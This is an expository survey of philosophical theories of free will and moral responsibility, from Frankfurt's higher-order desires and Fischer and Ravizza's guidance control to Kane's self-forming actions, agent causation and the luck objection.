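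He illustrates this with two addicts who crave the same drug and can't resist it. The *unwilling addict* also wants not to take it, and wants to act on that desire instead of the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a will he doesn't want, so he doesn't act of his own free will. The *willing addict* wants the craving to move him. He takes the drug of his own free will and can be responsible for taking it, although he has no alternative.

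Even the willing addict lacks freedom of the will. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt says that a person exercises this freedom by *bringing* his will into line with his second-order volitions. The willing addict hasn't done this, because his craving would win whatever he thought of it. So Frankfurt distinguishes having a free will from acting of one's own free will, and the addict's responsibility depends only on the second. Many people will still hesitate to blame a man for an act he couldn't have resisted. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends Frankfurt's judgment about both men on the grounds that they differ in how far their actions express their selves.

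Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires in 1975. A first-order desire can feel alien to the person who has it, which is why Frankfurt added a second level. But second-order desires can also conflict or feel alien. If a third-order desire has to settle which second-order desire is really the person's own, a fourth-order desire may have to settle the same question about the third, and so on. Frankfurt needs to explain why the series stops at any level.

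The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* traces Harry Frankfurt's attempts to explain what ends the series of higher-order desires. In 1987 he said that it ends when no other desire opposes a person's higher-order volition and she judges that further thought wouldn't change her mind. But an addict who has wearily given up the struggle could also meet these conditions, and she doesn't seem to stand behind her craving. In 1994 he added that the person must be active in forming her will, so that she is *wholehearted* about it.

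Watson proposed that people act freely when they are moved by what they judge to be valuable. David Velleman asked why those judgments should represent a person any better than her desires do. Michael Bratman answered that long-term policies represent her best, because they connect her plans over time in much the same way as her identity does. Someone with a policy of working after dinner, for example, organizes her other plans around it.

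Of these proposals, Bratman's best explains why some attitudes should count as the agent's own. But responsibility may not require acting on such attitudes. People often do wrong against their own policies and without being wholehearted about it, and we blame them anyway. If a man promises himself never to shout at his children and then does, his disapproval of his temper doesn't excuse him. His responsibility seems to depend on whether he could control his temper, and a rival group of theories starts from control.

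### Guidance control

Fischer uses the example of a car with dual controls to distinguish two kinds of control. Sally, a learner, steers the car to the right. Her instructor lets her, but would have turned it right himself if she had started to go anywhere else. Sally has *guidance control*, because she steers the car to the right, but not *regulative control*, which would require her to be able to make it go elsewhere. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires only guidance control.

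Fischer and Ravizza explain guidance control in terms of responding to reasons. A person normally shows that she responds to reasons by acting differently when the reasons change, but Jones can't act differently while Black is watching. Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask whether the *mechanism* that actually produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons, rather than whether the whole person in her situation does. Black's device is not part of that mechanism, so they ignore it when they ask how the mechanism would respond to other reasons.

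The *Supplement to Compatibilism* has an example about a dancer called Matilda, and it can be extended to cover the whole theory. Matilda is waltzing and having the time of her life. Someone tells her that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her. She thinks, "I really ought to stop", and keeps dancing. Suppose also that the dance's organizer has a hidden device that would have kept her dancing if she had been about to stop, but it never operates. Fischer and Ravizza would assess her in this way:

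1. They identify the mechanism that actually operated. It was Matilda's ordinary deliberation, so they set the device aside.
2. They ask whether this mechanism is *regularly receptive* to reasons, meaning that it recognizes them in a pattern that makes sense. Matilda needs money, and she would see $1,000 as a good reason to stop. If she saw no reason to stop for $1,001, her responses would not form a sane pattern. Some of the reasons she recognizes must also be moral, and her mother's accident is one.
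3. They ask whether the mechanism is at least *weakly reactive*, meaning that it would lead her to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible case. Matilda wouldn't stop for $100 or for her mother, but she would stop for $1,000.
4. They ask whether the mechanism is *her own*. Matilda must have come to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. She must also have formed these beliefs in an appropriate way, and not through brainwashing, for example. Most people do this as they grow up.

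Matilda passes each test, so she is responsible for continuing to dance, even though the device made it impossible for her to stop. She would also pass in a deterministic world, because the tests concern what her deliberation would lead her to do if she had other reasons.

The theory requires much more receptivity than reactivity because people often knowingly do wrong. If responsibility required Matilda to act on every good reason she recognized, she wouldn't be responsible for ignoring her mother. But if it required only that she recognize and act on some reason or other, a person with bizarre and disconnected responses could count as responsible.

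### Which mechanism is it?

Weak reactivity seems too easy to satisfy. Fischer and Ravizza describe Brown, who is addicted to a highly pleasurable drug called Plezu. Brown knows he has good reasons to stop but would act only on an exceptionally strong one. Because he reacts to a reason in at least one possible case, the theory seems to imply that he is responsible for taking the drug.

Fischer and Ravizza reply that the exceptional reason would give Brown more energy or focus, so he would be acting from a different mechanism. His resisting the drug in that case would show nothing about the mechanism that makes him take it now. They need this reply because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any reason it recognizes. Michael McKenna objects that they have no basis for this reply, since one could just as well say that Brown has a single mechanism that reacts only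 to very strong reasons.

This objection is serious because similar reasoning could excuse Matilda. If an offer of $1,000 would sharpen her focus too, perhaps she would then be acting on a new mechanism, and her stopping for the money would tell us nothing about the one she acted on when she ignored her mother. Fischer and Ravizza need a rule for telling mechanisms apart that doesn't depend on already knowing who is responsible.

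Ishtiyaque Haji identifies a mechanism by the desire that leads to the action, together with whatever gives that desire its strength and the person's scheme of values. A severe addict's desire would then differ from an ordinary person's because his craving makes it so strong. Carolina Sartorio avoids mechanisms by looking at an action's actual causes, including the absence of certain reasons. For example, Matilda keeps dancing partly because nobody has offered her $1,000. Sartorio still has to explain which absences make someone sensitive to reasons.

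McKenna and Paul Russell raise another problem. If determinism is true and everything about the case were the same, Matilda would ignore her mother's accident every time. She shows her reactivity by responding to money, but people blame her for failing to respond to the accident. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that her response to money shows a general capacity, much as a pianist who can play many pieces probably could have played one that she chose not to. But a person might be able to act on offers of money and not on concern for her mother. Weak reactivity therefore doesn't distinguish someone who is unwilling to act on a moral reason from someone who is unable to.

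The ownership condition also implies that someone who has never accepted that other people may fairly blame him is not responsible for what he does, because he doesn't own his mechanism. This is awkward, since a refusal to see oneself as answerable is often part of what people blame a wrongdoer for. The condition helps to explain why sudden brainwashing excuses people, but manipulators could in principle also produce the history it requires.

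### Wolf's asymmetry

Susan Wolf asks whether a person can act for the *right* reasons. On her *Reason View*, responsible people are able to act in accordance with what is true and good. This makes praise and blame require different things:

- A person can deserve praise even if she could not have done otherwise.
- A person can deserve blame only if she could have done otherwise.

Suppose someone offers a woman money to torture a stranger, and she finds the idea so appalling that she can only refuse. Being able to accept would not give her any freedom worth having. But if a man accepts such an offer and was psychologically incapable of seeing or acting on the reasons to refuse, Wolf thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him for not refusing.

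The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would have objected to the first half. People said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, and Reid answered that this praised Cato's natural constitution, not Cato himself. A defender of PAP can also say that the woman deserves credit only if her earlier choices helped make her someone who must refuse. Wolf's view is easier to accept, because people usually praise someone for being decent without asking how she became so.

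Wolf's asymmetry fits the argument from "ought implies can", which supports PAP only for blame. It fits less well with the case of Black and Jones, since Jones seems blameworthy although Black has closed off the alternative. To agree that Jones is blameworthy, Wolf would need a sense of "able" in which an unused device doesn't take away Jones's abilities. Dana Nelkin, who defends a related view, says that Jones *could* have done otherwise.

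Wolf thinks blame requires alternatives, so she also has to explain how anyone in a deterministic world could have them. Like List, she separates physical determinism from psychological determinism, the thesis that a person's psychological states settle what she will do. She thinks blame is compatible with physical determinism but not with psychological determinism, which she thinks we have no reason to believe. Her account of blame therefore faces the same objections as List's account of alternatives, but her account of praise avoids them.

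### Resentment and the other reactive attitudes

Some compatibilists of P. F. Strawson's day justified blame and punishment by their usefulness in regulating behavior. Their opponents replied that usefulness was the wrong sort of justification, and that people had to deserve blame. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Strawson agreed that the compatibilist account left something out, but he looked for it in ordinary relationships rather than in a special kind of freedom, as the opponents did.

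If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that other people show us. Two related attitudes are indignation, which we feel when somebody wrongs a third person, and guilt, which we feel when we do wrong ourselves. These attitudes express a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of goodwill.

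Strawson then distinguishes two kinds of plea that lead people to give up resentment. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" suggest that the injury showed no ill will, though we could still resent the person for other things. "He's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" suggest that we should make the ordinary demand of this person only in part, or not at all. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat or train, whom we can fight but can't really quarrel with.

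His argument about determinism is roughly this:

1. Determinism doesn't imply that nobody ever shows ill will. A world where every injury was innocent would be the result of "universal goodwill", not of determinism.
2. It doesn't imply that everyone is psychologically abnormal either, since abnormality can't be the universal condition.
3. So determinism could undermine the reactive attitudes only by leading us to take the objective attitude towards everyone, including normal adults.
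4. People do this occasionally, as a relief from the strains of involvement. But doing it always would mean giving up ordinary human relationships, and Strawson finds it "practically inconceivable" that a theoretical belief could make us do that.

The second step needs more support if "abnormal" just means "unusual". A person with severe delusions is excused because he lacks some capacity, and everyone could lack a capacity. Strawson's better reply is that we take the objective attitude towards such a person because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because we think his behavior is determined. Most people plainly can take part in them. An incompatibilist has to claim that determinism would be a new excuse, unlike those that people already accept.

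The fourth step doesn't show that resentment would be justified if determinism were true. People may be unable to stop fearing harmless spiders, but that doesn't justify the fear. Strawson answers that our commitment to these attitudes as a whole is part of the framework of human life, and isn't open to review as a particular case of resentment is. He adds that if we could choose whether to keep them, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true. This second answer gives a good reason to keep the attitudes, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves them. It is also rather close to the appeal to usefulness that he thought inadequate.

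R. Jay Wallace has tried to fill this gap by asking when it is fair to hold someone to a moral demand. He derives the conditions of responsibility from the norms of fairness in our practices, not simply from the fact that we have those practices. An incompatibilist can then argue that blaming a determined agent is unfair. Wallace's approach therefore brings back the disagreement Strawson hoped to avoid, but it clarifies that the two sides have to argue about fairness.

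Watson's discussion of Robert Alton Harris shows how hard such judgments can be. Harris callously murdered two boys. Watson quotes a newspaper's description of the crime, then another article about Harris's life of abuse, cruelty and detention. Watson does not suggest that this history left Harris incapable of responsible action, but learning about it makes many readers less sure about blaming him. Strawson says we tend to take an objective attitude towards people who are "peculiarly unfortunate" in their upbringing, among others. Harris's case suggests that a person can deserve resentment and also call for that more detached view.

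### Explaining ordinary excuses

A theory of responsibility should explain why compulsion, delusion and immaturity excuse people. Frankfurt's theory does this least well, because a deluded person can be wholehearted about what he does. Strawson covers all three excuses but largely leaves others to explain which capacity is missing.

| Theory | What responsibility requires | Compulsion | Delusion | Immaturity |
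|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's hierarchy | The person acts on the desire she wants to act on | Excuses her only if she doesn't want the compulsive desire to move her | Not explained | Explained only for children too young to have second-order volitions |
| Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control | The action comes from her own mechanism, which recognizes a sane pattern of reasons and can act on some of them | The mechanism can't react to reasons | The mechanism doesn't recognize reasons in a sane pattern | The child doesn't yet grasp moral reasons or hasn't taken responsibility for the mechanism |
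| Wolf's Reason View | She can act for the right reasons, and for blame she could have done otherwise | She can't do what she sees is right | She can't see what is true or good | The child can't yet see it or act on it |
| Strawson's reactive attitudes | She shows good or ill will and can take part in ordinary relationships | Outside force shows no ill will, and inner compulsion calls for the objective attitude | Calls for the objective attitude | Calls for the objective attitude, at least in part |

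## What libertarian free will requires

Libertarian free will requires some chance in a person's choices, unlike the compatibilist theories described so far. Libertarians think that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so on their view some human choices, or something that leads to them, must be undetermined.

But chance alone is not enough for libertarian free will. Buchak points out in *Free Acts and Chance* that a choice that depends on a coin toss is no more up to the person than one determined by the past. Mark Balaguer describes a less obvious failure. Suppose Ruth's desires make each of her choices almost certain, with a probability of at least 0.9999999. Her choices are undetermined and seem to be her own, but they seem so because her desires all but guarantee them, not because of the tiny remaining chance. Balaguer thinks libertarians must also claim that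 the indeterminacy has something to do with the choice being hers.

Most libertarians think indeterminism matters because it leaves people real alternatives. A few, such as Eleonore Stump and Linda Zagzebski, agree with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having had an alternative. They object to determinism only because it would prevent anyone from being the ultimate source of an action. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that these libertarians must still explain how an undetermined choice can be up to someone, because they think that people often do have alternatives and that which one they take is then sometimes up to them.

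### Choices without causes

*Noncausal* theories hold that a free action need not have a cause, and some hold that it cannot have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains that libertarians once had little alternative to this view, because philosophers assumed that every cause guarantees its effect. Most now accept that a cause can produce its effect without guaranteeing it, as when a faulty switch usually lights a lamp but sometimes fails. Carl Ginet still thinks that a person would not control a choice that had earlier causes. If those causes produced the choice only with a certain probability, he says, chance would settle whether it happened.

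Noncausal theories have to explain why an uncaused event is something a person does rather than something that happens to her. Ginet answers that a basic action, such as a decision, has a distinctive feel, as if the person were directly making it happen. But he allows that someone else could produce an event with this feel by stimulating her brain, even if she had no relevant desire or intention. Such an event would hardly be an exercise of her agency. Hugh McCann holds instead that basic actions are by nature spontaneous and intentional. He thinks nothing more basic explains their spontaneity, so someone who doubts it has little to examine.

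Acting for a reason is the other difficulty. Suppose a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. She wants the glasses, and she would also like to wake him for company, though she knows he needs the sleep. She goes in. Most philosophers would say that she went in to get her glasses if her desire for them caused her to go in. Ginet can't require this. He says it is enough that she remembers wanting the glasses and intends her going in to satisfy that desire.

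If the desire for the glasses had no influence on her and the desire for company moved her instead, she would still meet Ginet's condition, but she would seem to have misunderstood why she went in. Ginet also explains the action by an intention, so he needs to say what her reason was for forming that intention, and the same kind of answer would start a regress. McCann makes the reason part of what the woman decides, which is to go in for the sake of getting her glasses. But people sometimes decide for many reasons at once, and it is hard to believe that every one of them is part of what they decide.

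These objections seem serious enough to make causes attractive again, provided that they leave the choice open.

### Chance before the decision

On *event-causal* theories, as on most compatibilist accounts, events such as having a desire or recognizing a reason cause free actions. But event-causal theories also require some step in that process to be undetermined. In the cautious version, that step comes early. In a model Alfred Mele developed, it is undetermined which of a person's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates. Her judgment about what is best may then determine her decision, and her decision may determine what she does.

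Suppose Ruth happens to remember a colleague who lost his job after criticizing a plan. She concludes that she had better keep quiet, and she does. The memory might not have come to mind, and then she would have spoken. Mele leaves it to chance whether a belief comes to mind only where she wouldn't control that even in a deterministic world, so she loses hardly any control. Yet conditions wholly outside her didn't guarantee her decision at any time before she made it.

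Laura Ekstrom's earlier theory put the chance a little later, when a person forms a *preference*, which she defined as a desire formed by critically evaluating what is good. The preference then determines the decision. Ekstrom thought that a person consists of their preferences, the beliefs they hold on reflection and their ability to form both, so a decision that comes from a preference comes from the person.

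Both theories are hard to reconcile with an assumption that incompatibilists usually make. It is not up to Ruth whether the memory occurs to her, or that she will decide to keep quiet if it does. The kind of reasoning used in the Consequence Argument then implies that it is not up to her whether she decides to keep quiet. An incompatibilist who accepts Mele's model has to reject this reasoning, but then it is unclear why she thought determinism threatened free will. Ekstrom has since criticized her own earlier account and now defends chance at the moment of choice.

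### Chance at the moment of choice

The simplest theory of this kind takes a good compatibilist account and adds that a person's reasons cause her decision without guaranteeing it. Ruth believes the plan is a mistake, but her fear of a row causes her to keep quiet. Until she decided, there was a chance that her belief would cause her to speak instead.

Christopher Franklin defends a theory like this in his 2018 book. Clarke, in *A Minimal Libertarianism*, a review of that book, quotes its four conditions, which amount to the following. A person's action is directly free, and she is directly responsible for it, if and only if:

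1. She has the general abilities that a responsible person needs, such as the ability to recognize moral reasons and to control herself in the light of them.
2. The action is a basic one, such as a choice.
3. Her reasons for it bring it about in the normal way.
4. Given the past and the laws of nature up to that moment, those reasons might not have caused it.

The fourth condition is too weak as written. Clarke imagines an agent who would have died on the spot if her reasons had not caused her action. She satisfies the condition, though she had no opportunity to choose anything else. Franklin's other statements suggest he means that the agent must have an opportunity to use her abilities in more than one way.

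The *luck objection* applies to any theory that leaves the choice open until the last moment. In Ruth's case, it goes like this:

1. Nothing determined Ruth's decision to keep quiet before she made it.
2. So there is a possible world exactly like ours up to that moment in which she decides to speak.
3. So nothing about Ruth, or about anything else before the decision, accounts for the difference between her deciding to keep quiet and her deciding to speak.
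4. So the difference is just a matter of luck.
5. If the difference is just a matter of luck, Ruth isn't responsible for her decision.

Franklin denies the third step. Ruth's fear of a row made silence more likely and then caused it, which he thinks is enough to explain why she kept quiet rather than speaking. If she had spoken, her doubts about the plan would have explained that in the same way. McCall and Lowe similarly argue that a reason can explain why someone did one thing rather than another without making it inevitable, and that in cases of real luck there are no such reasons.

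An undetermined decision need not be a mindless one. But Ruth has the same fear of a row, and the same doubts, in both worlds. Her fear explains her silence well enough, but it doesn't obviously explain why she acted on the fear rather than the doubts, and libertarians wanted that to be up to her.

### The replay argument

Van Inwagen, a libertarian, gave this worry its best-known form in a lecture in 2000, which Babakhanian (2024) quotes at length in *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism*. In his example, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. She tells the truth, and nothing determined that she would. God then returns the universe to its exact state one minute before she told the truth and lets events unfold again. He does this a thousand times while we watch.

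Van Inwagen supposes that after a hundred replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and that after a thousand the figures are 493 and 508. (The totals are 101 and 1,001, apparently because he counts the original occasion.) As the proportion of truthful outcomes settles near one half, he thinks, we will become convinced that what Alice does in the next replay is a matter of chance. But the next replay starts from the same state as the original occasion, so what she did then must have been a matter of chance too. If our welfare had depended on her honesty, it would have been just luck that she told the truth.

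Buchak sets out the steps:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then as the replays go on, the ratio of lies to truths will almost certainly settle at some definite number.
2. If the ratio would settle, then on the original occasion Alice had a definite probability of lying and a definite probability of telling the truth.
3. If an act has a definite probability at a certain time, it isn't a free act at that time.
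4. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it isn't free.

Most critics attack the third step, but Buchak attacks the first. Van Inwagen appears to rely on the law of large numbers, which explains why the share of heads settles down when someone keeps tossing a coin. That law applies only if the coin has the same probability of landing heads each time. The argument is meant to establish whether Alice's choice has any fixed probability, so it can't assume that it does. Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever, and nothing in the story makes this unlikely.

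Buchak has found a gap in the argument, but it doesn't help Franklin much, because he says that reasons affect a choice by raising its probability. Even if Alice's choices had no fixed probability, it wouldn't follow that she controlled them. Someone who watched the wild swings in Buchak's example would have no more reason to say that the next choice was up to Alice.

Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen uses "chance" in two senses. An event may be a matter of chance because it had a probability below 1, or because it happened without a purpose. An undetermined choice is a matter of chance in the first sense, but this alone doesn't make it unfree. A lack of purpose would make it unfree, but Alice's choice may still have a purpose.

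Shabo therefore restates the worry without the words "chance" and "luck". Clara is standing at a machine that will light either a red lamp or a white one, at random and with equal probability, if she turns a key. By turning it she accepts a large bet on red. Unknown to her, scientists have hidden a smaller device in her head, which works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and makes her equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone. When it fails, her own deliberation happens to leave the two decisions equally likely as well. Suppose she decides to turn the key. Shabo argues:

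1. If the device worked, her decision was no more up to her than which lamp lights.
2. If the device failed, her decision was no more up to her than if it had worked.
3. So even when nobody interferes, her decision is no more up to her than which lamp lights.

A libertarian will object to the second step because Clara acts on her own reasons only when the device fails. Shabo accepts this difference, but Clara has reasons for both options, and acting on one set doesn't show that it was up to her which set she acted on.

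We learn something about Clara from a decision that comes from her reasons, and many compatibilists would require little more. Libertarians who require alternatives also want her to have the power to select between the two options. If events, such as her having a reason, are the only causes of her decision, it is hard to identify anything that exercises this power.

Mele's more modest reply to the luck objection is that people shape the probabilities of their own later choices. If Ruth has often given in to her fear of rows, she may be partly responsible for how likely she now is to keep quiet. Her earliest choices can't get their freedom this way, but she made them as a small child, and a small child need only be slightly responsible for her choices. In Mele's example, a boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, although there was a chance that he would snatch it. He seems to deserve at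 least a little credit.

This is plausible, but we may praise a small boy mainly to encourage him. That kind of credit isn't basic desert, which is the kind at issue. If the luck objection shows that he deserves *nothing* in that sense, his later choices have no first bit of responsibility to build on.

### Kane's self-forming actions

Robert Kane, whose libertarian theory has attracted the most discussion, doesn't think every free choice has to be undetermined. An honest person's character may guarantee that she returns a lost wallet. She is still *ultimately responsible* for returning it if her own undetermined choices helped form that character. Kane calls these choices *self-forming actions* and thinks people make them when torn between two things they want.

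His current example, borrowed from van Inwagen, is John, who is thinking of stealing from a church poor box. He badly needs the money and is unlikely to get caught, but he knows that the box helps people who may need it more than he does. In the version of the theory that Kane developed from 1999, such a choice would go like this:

1. John tries to make the moral choice and, at the same time, tries to make the selfish one.
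2. The strength of each effort is indeterminate, somewhat as the position or momentum of a particle is in quantum physics. So nothing determines which effort will succeed.
3. One of them does succeed, and John makes that choice for the reasons behind it.
4. In choosing, he comes to want to act on those reasons more than on the others, and so he settles what kind of person he will be.

To answer the luck objection, Kane proposed that the agent makes two efforts at once, one toward each choice. A man who hits a glass tabletop to smash it may be responsible for smashing it, even if it was undetermined whether the glass would break, because he did what he was trying to do. If John tried only to be honest, this reasoning would apply only when he chose honestly. If he makes both efforts, he succeeds at something he was trying to do whichever way he chooses.

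The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several problems for Kane's account. People try to decide *whether* to steal, but it isn't clear what it would mean to try to decide *to* steal, and trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. More importantly, the man is to blame for breaking the tabletop only if he swung at it freely, so John's efforts would have to be free as well. Kane says that earlier free choices influenced those efforts, but this doesn't explain how the efforts behind a person's first self-forming action could be free.

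Kane (2021), in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, gives up the claim that John makes the two efforts at the same time. Instead, John's thinking at some point inclines him to steal without settling the matter. He then makes an effort to choose to steal, against the resistance of his moral qualms. This conflict creates indeterminacy in his brain, so the effort may fail. If it succeeds, he chooses to steal. If it fails, he makes no choice at that moment, rather than choosing honesty. He may then keep thinking until he makes another effort in either direction, or he may drop the matter.

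Kane uses this to reject the second step of the luck objection. Two opposite choices can't follow exactly the same deliberation, because the alternative to choosing to steal at that moment is not choosing yet. This removes some of the oddity and is probably truer to how people make hard decisions. But one can restate the objection with two worlds that are alike until John's effort succeeds in one and fails in the other. In the second world, he thinks again and walks away. Nothing beforehand explains why the effort succeeded in one world and failed in the other, yet John is a thief only in the first.

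Kane admits that some arbitrariness remains. He compares John to a novelist whose heroine faces a crisis before the author has worked out her character in enough detail to say what she will do. What the author writes next fits the heroine's past, though that past didn't require it. Someone who makes a self-forming choice is both author and character. She already has good enough reasons for the choice, but it is also a "value experiment" whose justification lies partly in the future. A compatibilist could accept most of this attractive description of a hard choice, because someone's *reasons* can leave a choice open even if the state of her brain does not.

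Philosophers usually class Kane's theory as event-causal, but in the 2021 article he rejects the label because mental states, he says, can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a climber wants to save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Kane thinks the missing element is the climber himself, understood as a complex system that uses feedback to guide its own processes towards a goal. He therefore calls his theory "agent-causal/event-causal".

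Kane says compatibilists need this kind of agent causation too, so it can't be what makes undetermined choices free. It is also much less than most people mean by "agent causation."

### The person as a cause

Many critics think event-causal theories leave out the person. As Runyan describes the complaint in *Events, agents, and settling whether and how one intervenes*, desires, beliefs and intentions cause things to happen, but nothing fills the agent's role of settling what she will do. *Agent-causal* theories give this role to the person. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind, and Roderick Chisholm revived it in the 1960s. On this view, when Ruth decides to keep quiet, she causes the decision, and her causing it doesn't consist in an event inside her causing it. She is a *substance*, a thing that lasts through time, and a substance can't be an effect, so no earlier event caused her and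 the decision literally starts with her.

If Ruth's reasons don't cause her decision, agent-causal theorists have to explain how she decides for a reason. Timothy O'Connor has the most developed answer. He holds that a decision is the event of an agent causing herself to have an intention. Ruth's wish to avoid a row explains her decision if she had the wish beforehand, believed that silence would satisfy it, and caused in herself an intention to keep quiet *in order to* satisfy it.

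This resembles McCann's proposal and has the same problems. It also differs from how people explain other events. If lightning starts a fire in dry brush, the dryness helps explain why the lightning caused a fire, because the dryness had some causal influence. Nobody would accept that explanation merely because the fire had a certain feature.

Randolph Clarke, the reviewer of Franklin's book, worked out a theory that avoids this difficulty by combining both kinds of cause. Leo is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie, and he has reasons for each:

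1. There is some probability that his reasons for honesty will cause a decision to tell the truth, and some probability that his reasons for lying will cause a decision to lie.
2. It is a law of nature that, in these circumstances, neither decision will occur unless Leo himself causes it.
3. Leo decides to tell the truth. His reasons for honesty cause the decision, without guaranteeing it, and so does Leo.

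Leo's reasons now explain his decision in the ordinary way, and he still originates it. Philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of causation can be combined like this.

The luck objection still applies to agent causation. Leo causes a decision to lie in a world exactly like ours until the moment of decision. Van Inwagen aimed his replay argument at agent causation in particular. If Alice causes the truth-telling in some replays and the lying in others, which one she will cause next still seems a matter of chance. Babakhanian finds the same problem in two libertarian readings of Thomas Aquinas, one of which puts the undetermined step in the intellect's judgment and the other in the will's assent.

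An agent-causal theorist can answer that the difference between the two worlds is a difference in how Leo exercises his free will, so it isn't luck. This answer is correct if agent-causing a decision is exercising control over it. But meeting the luck objection requires a reason to believe that it is, and the theory is mostly a restatement of the idea that Leo determines the outcome himself.

Some philosophers also find causation by a substance mysterious. When we say that water dissolves sugar, we normally mean that events involving the water dissolve it. In recent decades, others have argued that causation by substances is basic throughout nature, so people would be no exception. But then an electron might also be an undetermined originator. Ruth would differ from the electron in acting for purposes, a difference compatibilists can also accept.

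### What control does indeterminism add?

Libertarians need indeterminism to increase an agent's control, not just do no harm. Suppose two agents have the same abilities and reasons, but the first agent's reasons guarantee the choice, while the second's only make it likely. It is hard to see why the second agent should have more control. Franklin calls this the problem of *enhanced control*.

Franklin's solution, in *The Problem of Enhanced Control*, is that control depends on opportunities as well as abilities. A concert pianist without a piano keeps all his skill but has less control than he would with one. By Franklin's definition, Ruth had the opportunity to speak at noon only if there is a possible world in which she speaks at noon and everything else is the same, except whatever depends on her speaking. In a deterministic world, nobody has an opportunity to do anything they don't do,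 because the past or the laws would have to be different. Indeterminism gives people such opportunities.

Clarke replies with two cases that have nothing to do with determinism. Sam doesn't help his neighbor because he doesn't care about him, and he would help only if he first took an interest. Ann promised to buy milk on the way home but forgot, even though she walked past a shop that had plenty. In any world where Sam helps or Ann buys the milk, something earlier must also be different. The definition therefore implies that neither had the opportunity, but "I don't care" and "I forgot" are not excuses.

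Franklin sometimes uses a looser definition, which allows earlier differences if they come from the person's own agency. This may solve the problem in Sam's case, but it doesn't clearly solve it in Ann's, because people usually remember things without doing anything to remember them. Clarke adds that changing someone's control isn't the same as increasing it, and that even an increase might leave too little control for free will.

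The usual argument for agent causation is that only a special power of the agent to cause decisions could provide the extra control. Franklin rejects this argument in *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist*. As Clarke reports, Franklin thinks that agents could exercise this power in a deterministic world too. A libertarian who believes in agent causation would then differ from a compatibilist who believes in it only by denying determinism at certain points. If indeterminism at those points adds control in her theory, it should also add control in event-causal theories.

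*The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), which criticizes Potter and Mitchell's recent libertarian theory, questions why anyone would want the extra opportunity. If Ruth's character, desires and deliberation all favor silence, a chance of speaking anyway would only make the choice less her own. This argument is persuasive when a person's reasons clearly favor one option. Kane's cases are different because John's character and desires don't decisively favor either side. Something still has to settle his choice, and in a deterministic world it would be a detail that the distant past had already fixed.

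The libertarian's best answer here is probably that indeterminism removes something other than John that would have settled the result before he was born, though it gives him no new power over the result. This matters a good deal to someone who thinks free will requires being the ultimate source of one's actions, but hardly at all to someone who thinks it is a matter of skill and self-control.

### What would have to be true of brains

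Unless decisions are completely independent of the brain, each theory implies something about how the brain works:

| Theory | What the brain would have to be like |
|---|---|
| Noncausal, in its strict form | The brain events that make up some decisions have no causes |
| Chance before the decision | Chance affects which beliefs come to mind or which preferences form, and the rest may be deterministic |
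| Chance at the moment of choice | While a person weighs her reasons, the state of her brain leaves more than one outcome possible until she decides |
| Kane's self-forming actions | Inner conflict makes it undetermined whether an effort to choose will succeed |
| Agent causation | Earlier events leave the decision open, and the person causes it in a way that isn't just one event causing another |

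The strict noncausal theory, which says that free actions can't have causes, has the most evidence against it. The Stanford entry gives the example of Tony, who goes to the store for chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she hadn't asked, he wouldn't have gone, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. Her request certainly seems to be one cause of his going. If so, the theory implies that actions as ordinary as Tony's are not free.

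The other theories need chance to affect decisions at the right stage, and it is unsettled whether physics involves chance at all. Kane relies on two assessments of whether chance could affect decisions in this way. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in 2009 that there was no evidence of quantum entanglement, a link between particles that has no classical counterpart, anywhere in the nervous system. But he thought nobody could rule out that chaos in the brain amplifies tiny quantum fluctuations enough to affect what people decide. In 2011 Robert Bishop argued that chance might alter when single neurons fire, and that the brain is sensitive enough to small differences for this to have larger effects.

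Neither of them showed that this happens. Finding that neurons fire irregularly wouldn't show it either, because a deterministic chaotic system can look just as irregular. Even if chance does affect decisions, it may enter at a level where there are no reasons or efforts. *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* (2022) develops this into a version of the luck objection, on which chance processes in the brain that nobody controls cause people's actions. Kane would answer that the chance only hinders John's effort, and that the effort causes the choice. Testing this would require identifying an effort of will in the brain and showing that its outcome was undetermined, and the evidence Kane cites falls far short of that.

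Agent causation is harder still to test. Derk Pereboom thinks people could have free will only if they were agent-causes. He argues that agent causation would have to be free of the laws of nature, and that the evidence suggests nothing is free of them. Clarke disputes that agent causation would have to be free of these laws. In his combined theory, it is a law of nature that Leo's decision won't occur unless Leo causes it.

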